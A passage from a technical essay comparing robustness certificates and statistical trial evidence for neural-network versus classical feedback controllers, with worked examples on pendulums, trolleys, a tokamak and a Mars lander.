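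This is a robustness certificate for a neural controller. The theorem specifies the region $|x| < 0.75$, which the machine cannot leave because $V$ would have to rise. If the motor strength were known to be exactly 1, the region would be $|x| < 1$.

### Bounding a network's output over a region

Nobody can work through a network with hundreds of neurons piece by piece like this, so a computer has to prove that $\dot V$ is negative at every point of a region, not just at the points it tests.

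The simplest method passes a range of inputs through the network. For $x$ between 0.4 and 0.7, the first neuron's output lies between 2.2 and 3.1 and the second's between 0.2 and 1.1, so $u$ lies between $-1.9$ and $-0.1$. This bound is correct but too loose to show that $x$ falls, because with $u = -0.1$ and the weakest motor, $\dot x$ could be as high as 0.625. In fact, $u$ is $-1$ throughout the range. The bound is loose because the method treats the two neurons' outputs as independent, although both depend on the same $x$.

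A better method keeps $x$ in the formulas. Both neurons are switched on over this whole range, so the terms in $3x$ cancel, $u = -1$ exactly, and $\dot x$ is at most $0.7 - 0.75 = -0.05$. If a neuron might be on or off within the range, the computer encloses its output between two straight lines. This loosens the bounds, and if they are too loose, the computer cuts the region into smaller boxes and bounds each one separately. With the simple method, boxes near $x = 0.7$ would have to be narrower than about 0.022. Cutting takes more computation as the number of dimensions grows, because halving every side of a box gives two boxes in one dimension and 32 in five.

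*Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training* (Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak, 2026) uses a verifier called α,β-CROWN, which combines linear bounds with branch and bound. The verifier computes a lower bound on a function over a box. If that bound is above zero, the function is positive everywhere in the box. If it is below zero, either the property is false or the bound is too loose, so a failure is as inconclusive as a failed small-gain test. The verifier also proves only strict inequalities, and $V$ does not decrease at the target, so the paper excludes a ball of radius about 0.03 around it.

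### Replacing the neurons by inequalities

An older approach treats the network as if it were model error. The output $w$ of a ReLU neuron always lies between zero and its input $v$, so it satisfies $w(v-w) \geq 0$, the same inequality used for a motor with a force limit in the discussion of integral quadratic constraints. The analyst replaces every neuron with an unknown component that obeys this quadratic constraint, then applies a robust-control test to the linear system that remains. The test searches for a quadratic function $V$ that decreases for every behavior the constraints permit. This search is a linear matrix inequality problem, which standard software solves quickly.

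For the unstable machine, let $v = 3x$ and let $w$ be $v$ clipped to $[-1, 1]$. The plain inequality can't prove stability because it permits $w = 0$, a dead motor. But $|w|$ is at least $|v|/\bar v$ as long as $|v|$ stays below a limit $\bar v$. With the weakest motor, $V$ then decreases if $\bar v < 2.25$, which again gives $|x| < 0.75$.

The substitution adds no conservatism with one state, but it can add a great deal with several, because $V$ must decrease even if every neuron takes its least favourable permitted value at once, which the real neurons may never do.

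### A pendulum with an uncertain motor

Junnarkar and colleagues measured that effect on a simulated pendulum balanced upright. The pendulum is a 0.15 kg mass on a half-metre rod, and its motor can exert at most 0.75 newton metres, 2% more than it takes to hold the pendulum horizontal. The controller is a recurrent network with eight neurons and two memory states, so the loop has four states, including the pendulum's two.

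The error set allows the motor to add an unknown torque $w$ to the commanded torque $\tilde u$, with

$$|w| \leq 0.25\,|\tilde u| \quad \text{at every instant.}$$

This covers a motor that is up to 25% too weak or too strong, including one whose strength changes abruptly or depends on the size of the command. It doesn't cover a delay, a sluggish motor or an unmodelled vibration. The permitted error is zero when the command passes through zero, but a delayed motor is still delivering the torque commanded a moment earlier. A classical disk can cover delays and lags because it limits the error at each frequency rather than at each instant, but its $W$ then has to rise well above 0.25 at high frequencies. Junnarkar and colleagues leave for future work the extension to integral constraints, which could describe such errors.

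They measured each certified region by its area in the plane of angle and angular velocity:

| Method | Area (rad · rad/s) | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix inequalities | 0.80 | 2 seconds |
| Verifier, same controller and same $V$ | 6.0 | 21 minutes |
| Verifier, $V$ retrained | 7.1 | 106 minutes |
| Verifier, controller and $V$ retrained | 8.1 | 115 minutes |

For scale, an ellipse that reaches 0.5 rad (29°) and 0.5 rad/s has an area of 0.79.

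Most of the improvement comes from a better proof. The first two rows describe the same controller with the same $V$, and that controller was safe over a region at least 7.5 times as large as the matrix inequalities could prove. The verifier analysed the neurons, the torque limit and the sine in the pendulum's equation directly, and needed a quadratic constraint only for the motor error, which is unknown. Retraining added another 35%. The motor also limits the region, because at 25% too weak it cannot hold the pendulum more than about 50° from upright.

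In the retrained versions, $V$ is a quadratic function multiplied by a factor between 0.75 and 1.25 that a second network computes, so it is positive by construction. The training objective rewards a larger region and penalises points where $V$ fails to fall. Random sampling can miss a sliver of such points, so the algorithm also follows the gradient towards the worst violations it can find. This search can find violations but cannot rule them out, so the verifier still has to prove the final result.

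In a companion experiment, the motor was exact but an outside torque of up to 0.075 newton metres disturbed the pendulum. The search found no violation in a region of area 13.1, and the verifier proved safety in 12.5 of it. The matrix inequalities proved it in only 0.16. The paper's headline 78-fold improvement comes from this comparison, and the verifier alone accounts for a factor of 51.

The areas are projections from four dimensions to two, so a pendulum that starts inside the region is covered only if the controller's two memory states also start at suitable values. The proof also applies to a pendulum that moves in steps of 0.01 seconds, computed by a simple approximation. A real pendulum moves continuously, and the difference, though probably small, is a model error that the set does not include.

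### A fixed error at every step

The motor error permitted for the pendulum shrinks to zero as the command does. Wang and colleagues instead use a fixed bound, allowing each coordinate of the true next state to differ from the model's prediction by up to $\delta$. The source of the difference doesn't matter, so in principle this covers any unmodelled effect that stays within the bound.

Their $V$ is a neural network that must be low wherever the machine may start and high in every unsafe state. Outside the goal region, it must also fall by a fixed amount at each step, for every next state the error permits. Since $V$ has a lower limit, the machine reaches the goal region in a finite number of steps, and it can't enter an unsafe state on the way because $V$ would have to rise. The guarantee covers reaching the goal region, not settling exactly on a point, which a fixed error would generally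 prevent.

One of the training methods limits how steep $V$ can be. If $V$ changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, an error of size $\delta$ can raise it by at most $L\delta$, so if $V$ would fall by $\epsilon$ without the error, it still falls with the error when $\delta < \epsilon/L$. For the pendulum, this argument alone would guarantee a $\delta$ of only about 0.001. Checking the trained networks directly with the verifier Marabou raised the guaranteed $\delta$ to 0.0084.

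Wang and colleagues tested two simulated plants, a pendulum that starts within 0.3 rad and 0.3 rad/s of upright, and a 12 kg spacecraft with four states that starts at rest up to a metre away in each direction from the craft it has to dock with. The largest certified $\delta$ rose from 0.0015 with ordinary training to 0.0084 for the pendulum, and from 0.0094 to 0.0172 for docking. They describe the pendulum result as a 4.6-fold improvement, but it depends on an unusually poor baseline. When they repeated the training five times, the baseline averaged 0.0042 and the best method 0.0081, about 1.9 times as high. The ratio for docking was nearly the same.

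These allowances are small for the pendulum. A velocity error of 0.0084 rad/s per 0.05-second step amounts to an unmodelled acceleration of 0.17 rad/s². At the edge of the starting region, gravity accelerates the model pendulum at about 4.4 rad/s², so a 4% error in that term would use up the whole allowance. The docking certificate leaves more room for error, since its $\delta$ corresponds to about a fifth of the spacecraft's full thrust.

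They also simulated 10,000 starting states with adversarial errors. At $\delta = 0.03$, the docking controller from ordinary training succeeded in 41% of runs, and those trained with steepness limits succeeded in 100%. Training against worst-case errors was less reliable outside the range of errors used in training. At $\delta = 0.05$, it gave a 17% success rate, compared with 34% for ordinary training. Random errors revealed no difference between the controllers at $\delta = 0.05$, since all of them succeeded in every run, including the pendulum controller certified only up to 0.0015.

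### Staying close to a reference model

*Validation of Neural Network Controllers for Uncertain Systems Using the Keep-Close Approach* (Zenati and Aouf, 2026) is meant to cover delays and hidden vibrations, which neither of these certificates was designed for. It mathematically compares two loops, one with the uncertain plant and the trained network, the other with a linear model and a trusted linear controller. Both loops start from the same state, and the aim is to bound the difference between their outputs.

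The difficulty is that the network responds differently to the true state than to the reference state. By the mean value theorem, this difference equals the network's slope at some point between the two states, multiplied by the distance between them. The point is unknown, but the slope has a limited range, so the network can be treated as a gain that varies within known limits. Integral quadratic constraints then describe the model error and the remaining training error, and a matrix inequality gives the bound.

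The theory accepts delays and unmodelled dynamics in the form of such constraints, but neither of the two worked examples contains any. The first is a simulated robot arm with one joint,

$$\ddot\theta = -10\sin\theta - 2\dot\theta + \tau,$$

where a 13-neuron network computes the torque $\tau$. The model error is the difference between $\theta$ and $\sin\theta$ for angles up to 90°, which is known exactly. Zenati and Aouf report that the arm deviates from the reference by at most 4% of the combined size of the target and reference signals, where size means the square root of the integral of the square.

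This bound does not limit the peak error. An error of one radian that lasts a hundredth of a second has a size of only 0.1 by that measure. The paper proves a second theorem that does limit the peak, but the figures for both examples come from the first. For the arm, the paper nevertheless draws the result as a band that the angle cannot leave.

The published coefficients also don't fit the result. With these coefficients, the network's torque near the rest position rises by 11.2 for each radian of arm angle. Gravity's restoring torque is only 10 per radian, so the linearised loop has the characteristic equation $s^2 + 2s - 1.2 = 0$, which has an unstable root at about $+0.49$. No valid certificate could cover that loop. The coefficients may be misprinted, since the simulated arm behaved well, but readers cannot reproduce the certificate from them.

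The second example is a simulated 600 kg lander descending through the atmosphere of Mars, with six states and a network of three 40-neuron layers. The error is the part of the aerodynamic drag that a linear model misses, and the total drag is below 2% of the engine's maximum thrust. The bounds on position are between 10% and 20% of the reference, measured the same way. In 100 simulated descents from several kilometres away, the lander missed its target by up to 170 metres in one horizontal direction and up to 460 metres in the other. One plotted descent is captioned as a failed landing even though it stays within the predicted band, so staying within the band does not guarantee a successful landing.

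Zenati and Aouf acknowledge that their analysis ignores sampling and computing delays and does not apply to networks with ReLU neurons, whose slope jumps.

### Building the constraint into the policy

Donti and colleagues corrected the network's commands instead of analysing the network. They first designed an ordinary robust linear controller, which comes with a quadratic $V$ and a bounded error set. At each instant, a final layer checks whether the network's command would make $V$ fall fast enough under the worst permitted error. If not, the layer replaces the command with the nearest one that would.

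For the unstable machine, suppose $V = x^2$ must fall at a rate of at least $V$. At $x = 0.3$, this requires $0.3 + 0.75u \leq -0.15$, so $u$ must be $-0.6$ or lower. If the network outputs $-0.2$, the final layer replaces it with $-0.6$. The linear controller's command always meets the requirement, so an acceptable command always exists. The guarantee therefore holds for any values of the network's weights, even during training.

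The experiments covered five simulated plants, including a cart with a pole, a quadrotor moving in a vertical plane and a small power grid. They treated model error as a disturbance whose size at each instant could not exceed a known function of the state and the command. For the cart and the quadrotor, the disturbance represented linearisation error, so the guarantee held only near equilibrium.

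On the quadrotor, the network trained by reinforcement learning had an average cost of 8.3, compared with 13.8 for the robust linear controller. Under adversarial disturbances, the costs were 27 and 65. On the power grid, the network also did better on average, but its cost under adversarial disturbances was 8.9, compared with 0.99 for the linear controller. The network was stable in both cases, but the proof guaranteed only stability. An ordinary linear-quadratic regulator, designed without the error set, went unstable on all five plants under adversarial disturbances, so it was no safer here than an unconstrained network.

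### Differences from a classical certificate

All these certificates depend on the same premise about the plant as the trolley's certificate, and the evidence for that premise has to come from the same sources. A proof covering motor errors of up to 25% would not have protected the Delta III against its 4 Hz mode, whether a network or a linear formula computed the commands. None of the four works includes a hardware test of its controllers or a measurement of how far a physical machine departs from the model.

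Most of the neural certificates hold only within a stated region. Classical margins are local too, as the limited actuator example showed, but they usually come without one, so the engineer has to find out separately where they stop holding.

Model size is a more serious difference. The pendulum with its controller has four states, and the lander has six. The Delta III's 56 roll modes alone add 112 states to a model. Computing a Nyquist curve for a linear model of that size is routine, but dividing a region with more than a hundred dimensions into boxes is infeasible. The method of Donti and colleagues scales better because it doesn't divide up a region, but it needs a robust linear controller to start from.

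These certificates also depend on the verification software being correct. Anyone can check the trolley's delay margin by hand, but verifying the pendulum's area of 8.1 took 96 minutes on a graphics processor. A short simulation exposes a false counterexample, but a false proof caused by a bug or a rounding error could go unnoticed. Marabou could not handle the sine in the pendulum's equation, so Wang and colleagues also relied on a second program to enclose it between straight segments. Advanced classical methods have the same weakness. As one baseline, Donti and colleagues tested a robust controller without a network, which solves a matrix inequality at every step. In theory it was stable for the whole error set, but numerical problems in the solver made it unstable on the quadrotor.

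## Evidence from trials and randomised simulation

A neural policy for a machine with many states usually has no certificate, so its designers rely on trials. They train the policy on many versions of a simulator, test it on many more, and run it on the hardware.

### Training on randomly varied simulators

In domain randomisation, the simulator draws a new set of parameters $\xi$ (masses, friction, delays) at the start of each training run, from ranges the designer has chosen. The training algorithm looks for the network weights $\theta$ with the best average result, whereas a worst-case design looks for the best result on the least favourable plant in the uncertainty set:

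$$\text{average: } \max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim D}\,[J(\theta,\xi)], \qquad \text{worst case: } \max_\theta\; \min_{\xi\in\mathcal{P}}\, J(\theta,\xi).$$

Here $J$ is the total reward in one run and $D$ is the distribution of the parameters. A policy that scores 101 in 99.9% of runs and zero in the rest averages 100.9, so by the average criterion it beats a policy that scores 100 every time.

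If the ranges are too narrow, the real machine may lie outside them. Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026) point out in *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* that if the ranges are too broad, the simulator produces situations that no policy can handle, which makes training noisier and the policy worse. Designers of classical controllers face the same trade-off when they choose an uncertainty set.

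Policies with good average rewards can also fail often. Curcio and colleagues trained four types of policy with domain randomisation on a simulated cart-pole and a simulated quadrotor. On each plant, all four converged to similar average rewards. In tests, however, they broke a safety limit, such as the permitted cart position, in 2.6% to 54% of scenarios.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose a policy fails in a fraction $p$ of runs. The probability that $n$ independent runs are all clean is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit on $p$ is the value at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

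$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

| Clean trials | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 500 | 0.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

One failure in 500 trials would raise the limit from 0.6% to about 0.95%.

This calculation needs no model of the plant or the network, so it works for a policy of any size, but the trials must be independent. If the designer runs one trolley 500 times, she has tested 500 starting positions but only one camera, whose delay may be unusually short. If she runs ten trolleys 50 times each, she has only ten independent samples of whatever differs between trolleys, and the upper limit on the fraction of bad trolleys is 26%.

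The trials must also come from the conditions of use. Thousands of trials can be run in simulation, but the limit then applies to the simulator's distribution. There are rarely enough hardware trials on the real plant to give a low limit.

Curcio and colleagues built this kind of test into training. For each run, their algorithm draws a random starting state and disturbance, and it accepts the policy only if no run breaks a limit or falls short of a promised reward. They require 99% confidence that the failure rate is at most 1%, which takes 459 runs without a failure by the formula above. If a run fails, the algorithm adds it to the training set, retrains the policy and restarts the test. Once a policy passes, the algorithm enlarges the region of starting states and repeats the process. The final regions had 6 times the original volume for the cart-pole and 224 times for the quadrotor. The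 axes of the region grew by an average of about 57% in both cases, but the quadrotor's volume increased more because its region has more dimensions.

Repeated testing weakens the guarantee unless the designer accounts for it. A policy that fails slightly more than 1% of the time has about a 1% chance of passing one test. If the algorithm tests 50 such policies, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%.

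Some policies that passed the test also failed later. A cart-pole policy that had passed over the smallest region could not stabilise the cart-pole when deployed, and neither of the corresponding quadrotor policies completed its course in a more detailed simulator. The test had bounded their failure rates for one distribution of scenarios, and these trials came from a different one.

Engineers also test classical controllers in randomised simulations and in flight. Like the certificates, the simulations don't cover errors left out of the uncertainty model, such as the pitching-moment error that the X-43A team's model omitted. Flight tests expose the controller to real conditions, but engineers can run only a few of them. After ten launches without a failure, a rocket's failure rate could still be as high as 26% (at 95% confidence), so its engineers have to get most of their assurance from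 models and ground tests.

### How a rare combination escapes

Randomised simulation can put a limit on the failure rate and still miss an unstable case, as the trolley with the late camera and the hanging load shows. With the load attached, a delay between 0.95 and 1.59 seconds makes the loop unstable. Suppose the simulator draws the delay evenly between zero and one second and independently attaches a load in 2% of runs. The delay exceeds 0.95 seconds in 5% of runs, so both conditions occur in one run in 1,000 on average. The chance that 500 runs all miss the combination is $0.999^{500}$, or about 61%.

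Even a run that included it could look normal, because with a one-second delay the oscillation takes more than four minutes to double in amplitude.

The statistical limit of 0.6% is still correct here, because the true rate is 0.1%, but it applies to the whole population of trolleys. If the delay and the load stay the same for the life of a trolley, one trolley in 1,000 is always unstable and the other 999 are always stable. In a warehouse that hangs a load from every trolley, 5% of them would be unstable. By contrast, no valid worst-case proof exists for the whole set, because the set contains unstable trolleys.

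More uncertain parameters make bad combinations harder to find. If a failure requires three independent parameters to be in the worst tenth of their ranges, it turns up once in 1,000 draws. With five parameters it turns up once in 100,000.

Sampling can also miss a failure completely if the simulator varies the plant in the wrong way. Modares (2026), in *Data-Driven LQR with Uncertainty Refinement and Domain Randomization*, gives the example

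$$x_{k+1} = \begin{bmatrix} 0.4 & 1-\eta \\ \eta & 0.4 \end{bmatrix} x_k, \qquad 0 \le \eta \le 1.$$

For a constant $\eta$, the eigenvalues are $0.4 \pm \sqrt{\eta(1-\eta)}$, which never exceed 0.9 in size, so the state decays to zero. A simulator that draws $\eta$ once per run will therefore never show an instability, however many runs it does. But if $\eta$ alternates between 0 and 1, the state can grow by 30% every two steps, as the swing did in the earlier loop whose actuator strength alternated.

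Modares combines the two approaches. His algorithm improves average performance over a sample of models, but accepts only controllers that it can prove stable for every constant $\eta$ in the range. It divides the range into cells and proves stability separately in each, so the guarantee does not cover a plant whose $\eta$ jumps between cells.

Average and worst-case results can differ widely. In tests by Donti and colleagues, one of the unconstrained networks had the lowest average cost on all five simulated plants, but became unstable on four of them under adversarial disturbances within the permitted bounds. They also trained a policy against a simulated adversary. It did about as well as the robust linear controller on the cart-pole and the quadrotor, but became unstable on two other plants.

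### PAC-Bayesian certificates

The $3/n$ limit also assumes that the designer fixed the controller before running the trials. Suppose instead that she tries 1,000 candidates on the same 500 trials and keeps one with a clean record. She may have picked a controller that was merely lucky. To allow for this with $K$ candidates, she can require the total chance of a misleading clean record to stay below 5%:

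$$K(1-p)^n \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{\ln K + 3}{n}.$$

With 1,000 candidates and 500 trials, the limit is 2% instead of 0.6%.

A neural network has infinitely many possible settings, so the designer cannot count candidates. PAC-Bayesian ("probably approximately correct") methods instead use two probability distributions over controllers, a prior $\pi$ that she chooses before seeing the data and a posterior $\rho$ that she chooses afterwards. The penalty for choosing with the data is the Kullback–Leibler divergence $\mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\pi)$, which is small if the posterior is close to the prior. When she picks a single controller from $K$ that the prior weights equally, the divergence equals $\ln K$, the same penalty as before.

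Herceg (2026), in *PAC-Bayesian Certificates for Quadratic Closed-Loop Control*, applies this to the quadratic costs that linear-quadratic regulators minimise. Let $L$ be a controller's expected cost under new disturbances and $\hat L$ its average cost over $n$ recorded ones. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every choice of $\rho$ satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_\rho[L] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_\rho[\hat L] + \inf_{\lambda}\left\{ \frac{\mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\pi) + \ln(n/\delta)}{\lambda(n-1)} + \frac{\mathbb{E}_\rho[\psi]}{\lambda} \right\}.$$

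The function $\psi$ limits how far a controller's cost on the sample can fall below its true cost by chance. It is large for controllers that strongly amplify disturbances, so minimising the whole bound steers the design away from them. The number $\lambda$ balances the two penalties. The bound applies to a controller drawn at random from $\rho$, but few engineers would want to deploy a controller chosen that way. Because the cost is quadratic, Herceg can transfer the guarantee to the mean of $\rho$, with a correction term, and deploy that controller instead.

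In simulations of a double integrator (in effect a mass pushed by a force), the method gave lower costs on new disturbances than ordinary optimisation when data were scarce. But the certificate takes the plant's matrices as known, so it does not cover errors in them. It also assumes that the recorded disturbances are independent Gaussian samples from the distribution the machine will meet in use. It limits only the average cost, so a few runs could still be very bad.

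Conformal prediction addresses model error directly. If a designer measures the model's prediction error on each of 19 runs, and a twentieth run is exchangeable with them (all orderings of the 20 runs are equally likely), the twentieth has at most a 1 in 20 chance of having a larger error than all the others. The largest of the 19 errors therefore bounds the next one with at least 95% probability. *Contraction-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Nonlinear Control with Statistical Robustness* (2025) uses this idea to bound the tracking error of a learned policy whose model is inexact. Exchangeability fails if the new run is on a worn machine, or if the policy takes the machine into states that the earlier runs never reached. The paper's bound also requires the learned policy to track better than a reference policy.

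### Experiments on plants that differ from the model

The most direct evidence would come from running classical and learned controllers on the same imperfectly modelled machine. In *Control Synthesis with Reinforcement Learning*, Xu and Tran (2025) did the learned-controller half of this experiment. They trained two policies to balance a real pendulum on a motor-driven cart, one on a detailed nonlinear model and the other on a linear model without friction. Both policies used the same algorithm and network design, with hidden layers of 36 and 10 neurons. By their published parameters, the motor's electrical braking resists the cart with 7.7 newtons for each metre per second, and friction adds another 5.4, so the linear model omitted about 41% of the damping on the cart.

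The policy trained on the linear model and the one trained on the detailed model both worked in simulation. The first also balanced the pendulum in the detailed model, although the cart moved slightly past its limit of 0.2 metres. On the real machine, that policy failed in three of five runs, after about 4, 5 and 30 seconds. In the other two, it kept the pendulum up for more than 40 seconds, but the cart shook constantly. The policy trained on the detailed model balanced the real pendulum and recovered from taps that tilted it by up to about 14°.

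Five runs per policy are weak statistical evidence. If both policies were equally reliable and three of the ten runs failed, there would be a one in twelve chance that all three failures came from the linear-model policy. The constant shaking makes chance a less plausible explanation. Xu and Tran also simulated about 81,000 starting states on the detailed model, and the policies stabilised 20% and 57% of them. The search concentrated on starting states near earlier successes, so these percentages are not success rates for normal use. Xu and Tran did not run a classical controller, so it is unclear whether a linear-quadratic regulator designed from the same frictionless model would have failed too.

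*Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak* (Xing, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compares a neural policy with two classical controllers, a linear-quadratic regulator (LQR) and a PID controller. A tokamak confines hot plasma in a magnetic field, and a vertically stretched plasma drifts up or down unless a controller holds it in place. The researchers designed the LQR and trained the policy on a model reconstructed from one plasma discharge, then tested all three controllers on a model reconstructed from another, without retuning them. The simulation included noise, a one-millisecond measurement delay and a voltage limit, and the target position moved 50 mm and back in a quarter of a second.

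| Controller | Time-weighted tracking error (10⁻⁵ m·s²) | Typical coil voltage (V, root mean square) |
|---|---|---|
| PID | 6.7 | 35.7 |
| LQR | 96.1 | 37.7 |
| LQR with integral action | 9.2 | 36.8 |
| Neural policy | 14.1 | 24.4 |
| Neural policy with integral action | 3.1 | 30.3 |

Integral action, the accumulated-error term of a PID controller, corrects a constant offset caused by a wrong model. Adding it to the regulator cut the error by a factor of ten. With integral action in both, the errors of the regulator and the neural policy still differed by a factor of three. Adding integral action, an ordinary design decision, therefore mattered more than the choice between a classical and a learned controller, and testing only the plain regulator would have made learning look far better.

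The comparison also favours the policy because it trained on the full 386-state model, whereas the regulator's designers used a two-state simplification. The PID's integral time was 5 milliseconds, compared with 0.4 milliseconds in the operational version that Xing and colleagues used to check the simulator. That check also revealed a large model error. They had to multiply the simulated position signal by 2.6 to match one real discharge and by 2.3 to match another. These factors correspond to 8.3 and 7.2 dB of loop gain, more than the customary 6 dB margin, while the controller comparison used a factor of only 1.2.

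The policy then controlled the real plasma in more than ten discharges and kept the plasma steady whenever it was in control. In seven representative discharges, its average error was typically 1 to 5 mm, similar to the PID's, with less control effort. Ten trials without a failure give an upper limit of 26% on the failure rate. In an earlier set of 251 discharges under normal operation, about 29% ended in a loss of vertical control, but that figure covers whole discharges, whereas the policy was in control for only 200 milliseconds in the example the paper shows. The trials show that the policy can work on the machine, but they are too few and too short to show that it is safer. The team also ran the regulator on the tokamak, but cautions against ranking the two because the discharges differed.

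Hardware results for a hydraulic actuator were mixed. In *Contraction Metric Based Safe Reinforcement Learning Force Control for a Hydraulic Actuator* (2026), a learned agent continually adjusted a controller's gains so that the actuator would follow a varying force. An agent trained only in simulation did worse than fixed gains on three of four test signals and equally well on the fourth. An agent trained on the actuator had 6% to 13% less error than the fixed gains on three signals, but on the slowest, at 0.5 Hz, its error was 5.5 newtons, compared with 3.3 newtons for the fixed gains. The fixed gains were the largest values the agent could choose, so a separately tuned controller might have done better.

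Curcio and colleagues compared two learned policies, one trained with noise and one without, with a linear controller on a real cart-pole and a real quadrotor. With the cart starting 0.28 metres from its target, the noise-trained policy settled in 1.7 seconds and the linear controller in 19.3. When a powerful fan disturbed the cart-pole, they took 1.2 and 2.4 seconds, and the policy trained without noise took the full 20 seconds. The quadrotor failed in the fan's wind with the linear controller but completed the course with the learned policies. In a detailed simulator without the fan, all three controllers had performed about equally well. The linear controller was a weak baseline because its proof covered only the nominal linear model. A controller designed for a realistic set of model errors would have been a better test of what robust control can do.

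*Leveling the Playing Field* (2025) examined earlier claims that reinforcement learning outperforms geometric control, a classical nonlinear method, at making a quadrotor with a fixed arm follow a path. In a comparison on equal terms, the gap was much smaller than previously published. The learned controller was better at fast manoeuvres, while the geometric controller had less steady-state error and was better at slow tasks.

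None of these hardware experiments included a classical controller with a certificate over a measured uncertainty set, so fair comparisons under model error are scarce. In a fair comparison, both design teams would need the same model and the same tuning time, and both controllers would have to be tested on the same changes in the plant. The experiment would also need many more runs, because reliably distinguishing a 5% failure rate from a 1% failure rate takes nearly 300 runs per controller.

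## Whether the gap is one of kind or of degree

There are so few fair experiments that most of the disagreement about certificates rests on argument. A proof over a well-measured set is clearly worth more than a handful of trials. It is less clear whether a classical certificate gives more assurance than a neural policy can offer or a different kind of assurance. The difference is one of kind if no amount of additional evidence for the neural policy could remove it.

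### The argument for a difference of degree

The argument has four premises:

1. A certificate guarantees stability only if the plant lies in the uncertainty set.
2. Whether the plant lies in the set is an empirical question, and engineers can get the answer wrong.
3. Nobody can be more confident in the machine than in the claim that it lies in the set.
4. The evidence for neural policies is conditional in the same way.

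If all four hold, a classical certificate is at best stronger evidence of the same kind.

A certificate is conditional because of the form of the theorem, but some of the conditions are weak. If a linear-quadratic regulator measures every state and only the motor's strength is uncertain, the designer needs to know only that the motor delivers more than half the modelled force.

Engineers can be wrong about the uncertainty set, as the X-43A's were. But they are much less likely to be wrong about a camera delay they can measure in an afternoon than about vibration modes nobody has looked for. A fallible premise can still be very likely to be true, so fallibility alone doesn't reduce a certificate to the level of other evidence.

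The argument requires only that a certificate alone justifies no more confidence in the machine's stability than the designer has in the certificate's premise. The stronger claim, that her total confidence cannot exceed her confidence in the premise, is false, because a machine can be stable even when the premise fails. The trolley with a delay of 0.6 seconds lay outside its uncertainty set and was still stable. A designer who is 98% sure that her trolley belongs to the set should therefore be at least 98% sure that it is stable, and usually more. Any extra confidence has to come from other evidence, such as trials or experience with similar machines.

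A proof about a neural controller is conditional in exactly the same way as a classical certificate, since it also holds only for a stated error set. Hardware trials are less similar, because the tested machine contains all its own unmodelled dynamics and nobody has to describe them. They instead rely on future machines and surroundings resembling the tested ones, which can be a safer or riskier assumption than one about a model.

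With these repairs, the argument refutes the claim that classical controllers guarantee the machine's behaviour while neural policies don't. But it doesn't show that the difference is only one of degree, because two conditional arguments can still differ in what they establish when their conditions hold.

### What doubt about the model costs

A formula for combining a proof with doubts about its premises comes from Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, a paper about catastrophic risks such as those once feared from particle colliders. Let $d$ be the probability that the safety argument is unsound, $p_1$ the probability of failure if it is sound, and $p_2$ the probability of failure if it is not. The overall probability of failure is then

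$$p = (1-d)\,p_1 + d\,p_2.$$

A safety report gives only $p_1$. Suppose it puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If the chance that the argument has a flaw is one in a thousand, and the chance of catastrophe given a flaw is also one in a thousand, the total chance is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure.

Ord and colleagues also consider reports that a catastrophe is impossible, which establish only that $p_1 = 0$. A robustness certificate is such a report if failure means instability and the argument counts as sound only when the plant belongs to the set. The first term is then zero, so all the remaining risk comes from the possibility that the argument is unsound.

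They divide that possibility into failures of theory, model and calculation. For a certificate, the theory is something like the small-gain theorem, which leaves little room for doubt. The calculation can range from a line of algebra to 96 minutes of computing by a verifier. The model includes the uncertainty set, and this is where the X-43A's analysis failed. One of their examples is the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, which yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. The designers understood the physics, but their model left out the contribution of lithium-7, which supplied most of the energy.

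To see what the formula implies for a controller, take the trolley with the sluggish motor and suppose that its certificate covers every camera delay up to 1.2 seconds. The probabilities here are invented. The designer puts the chance that the trolley lies outside the set at 2%, perhaps because someone might hang a load from it. She puts the chance of failure in that case at 30%, since many departures are harmless, as the hanging load is if the camera is fast. Then

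$$p = 0.98 \times 0 + 0.02 \times 0.30 = 0.6\%.$$

This matches the 95% upper limit that 500 clean trials give. That limit is calculated from a count, and the true failure rate may be well below it, whereas the certificate's figure is a best estimate based on two guesses. Guesses of 0.5% and 10% would have given 0.05%, and guesses of 10% and 50% would have given 5%.

Ord and colleagues use retractions as a rough guide to how often scientific arguments fail. They cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received the scrutiny that the top ones do. Nobody has a comparable figure for uncertainty sets, so it is hard to do better than guess. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that risk managers who cannot avoid a choice have to use imprecise and contested probabilities. That justifies making the estimate, but it doesn't make the 0.6% accurate.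 The formula is more useful for seeing how the figure changes with its inputs.

The trials need a similar allowance for doubt. If there is also a 2% chance that they were unrepresentative, and a 30% chance of failure in that case, the 0.6% limit rises to about 1.2%. With equal doubts, the certificate therefore gives the lower estimate of risk, because it adds no risk when its premise is true. The doubts may differ, though, since a designer might reasonably trust 500 runs on real trolleys in the real warehouse more than her own list of what can go wrong with them.

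Now change the operating conditions:

| Conditions | Estimate from the certificate | 95% limit from the trials |
|---|---|---|
| As before | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| Every camera is 1.2 seconds late | At most 2% | 26% |
| Every trolley carries a hanging load | 30% | None |

With slow cameras, the theorem still covers every trolley in the set. Trolleys outside it may do worse, because a delay of 1.2 seconds combined with a hanging load makes the loop unstable. But even if all of them failed, the total failure rate would be 2%, provided that the new cameras don't bring another problem that raises the designer's doubt. If only ten of the 500 trials used a camera that slow, only those ten still count, and even if all were clean, they are consistent with a failure rate as high as 26%.

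When every trolley carries a load, the certificate's premise is false and the estimate rises to 30%. If none of the trials included a load, they give no limit. However, the designer could run 500 new trials with loads and, if none failed, get back to 0.6% without understanding how a load swings. A new certificate would require a model of that motion.

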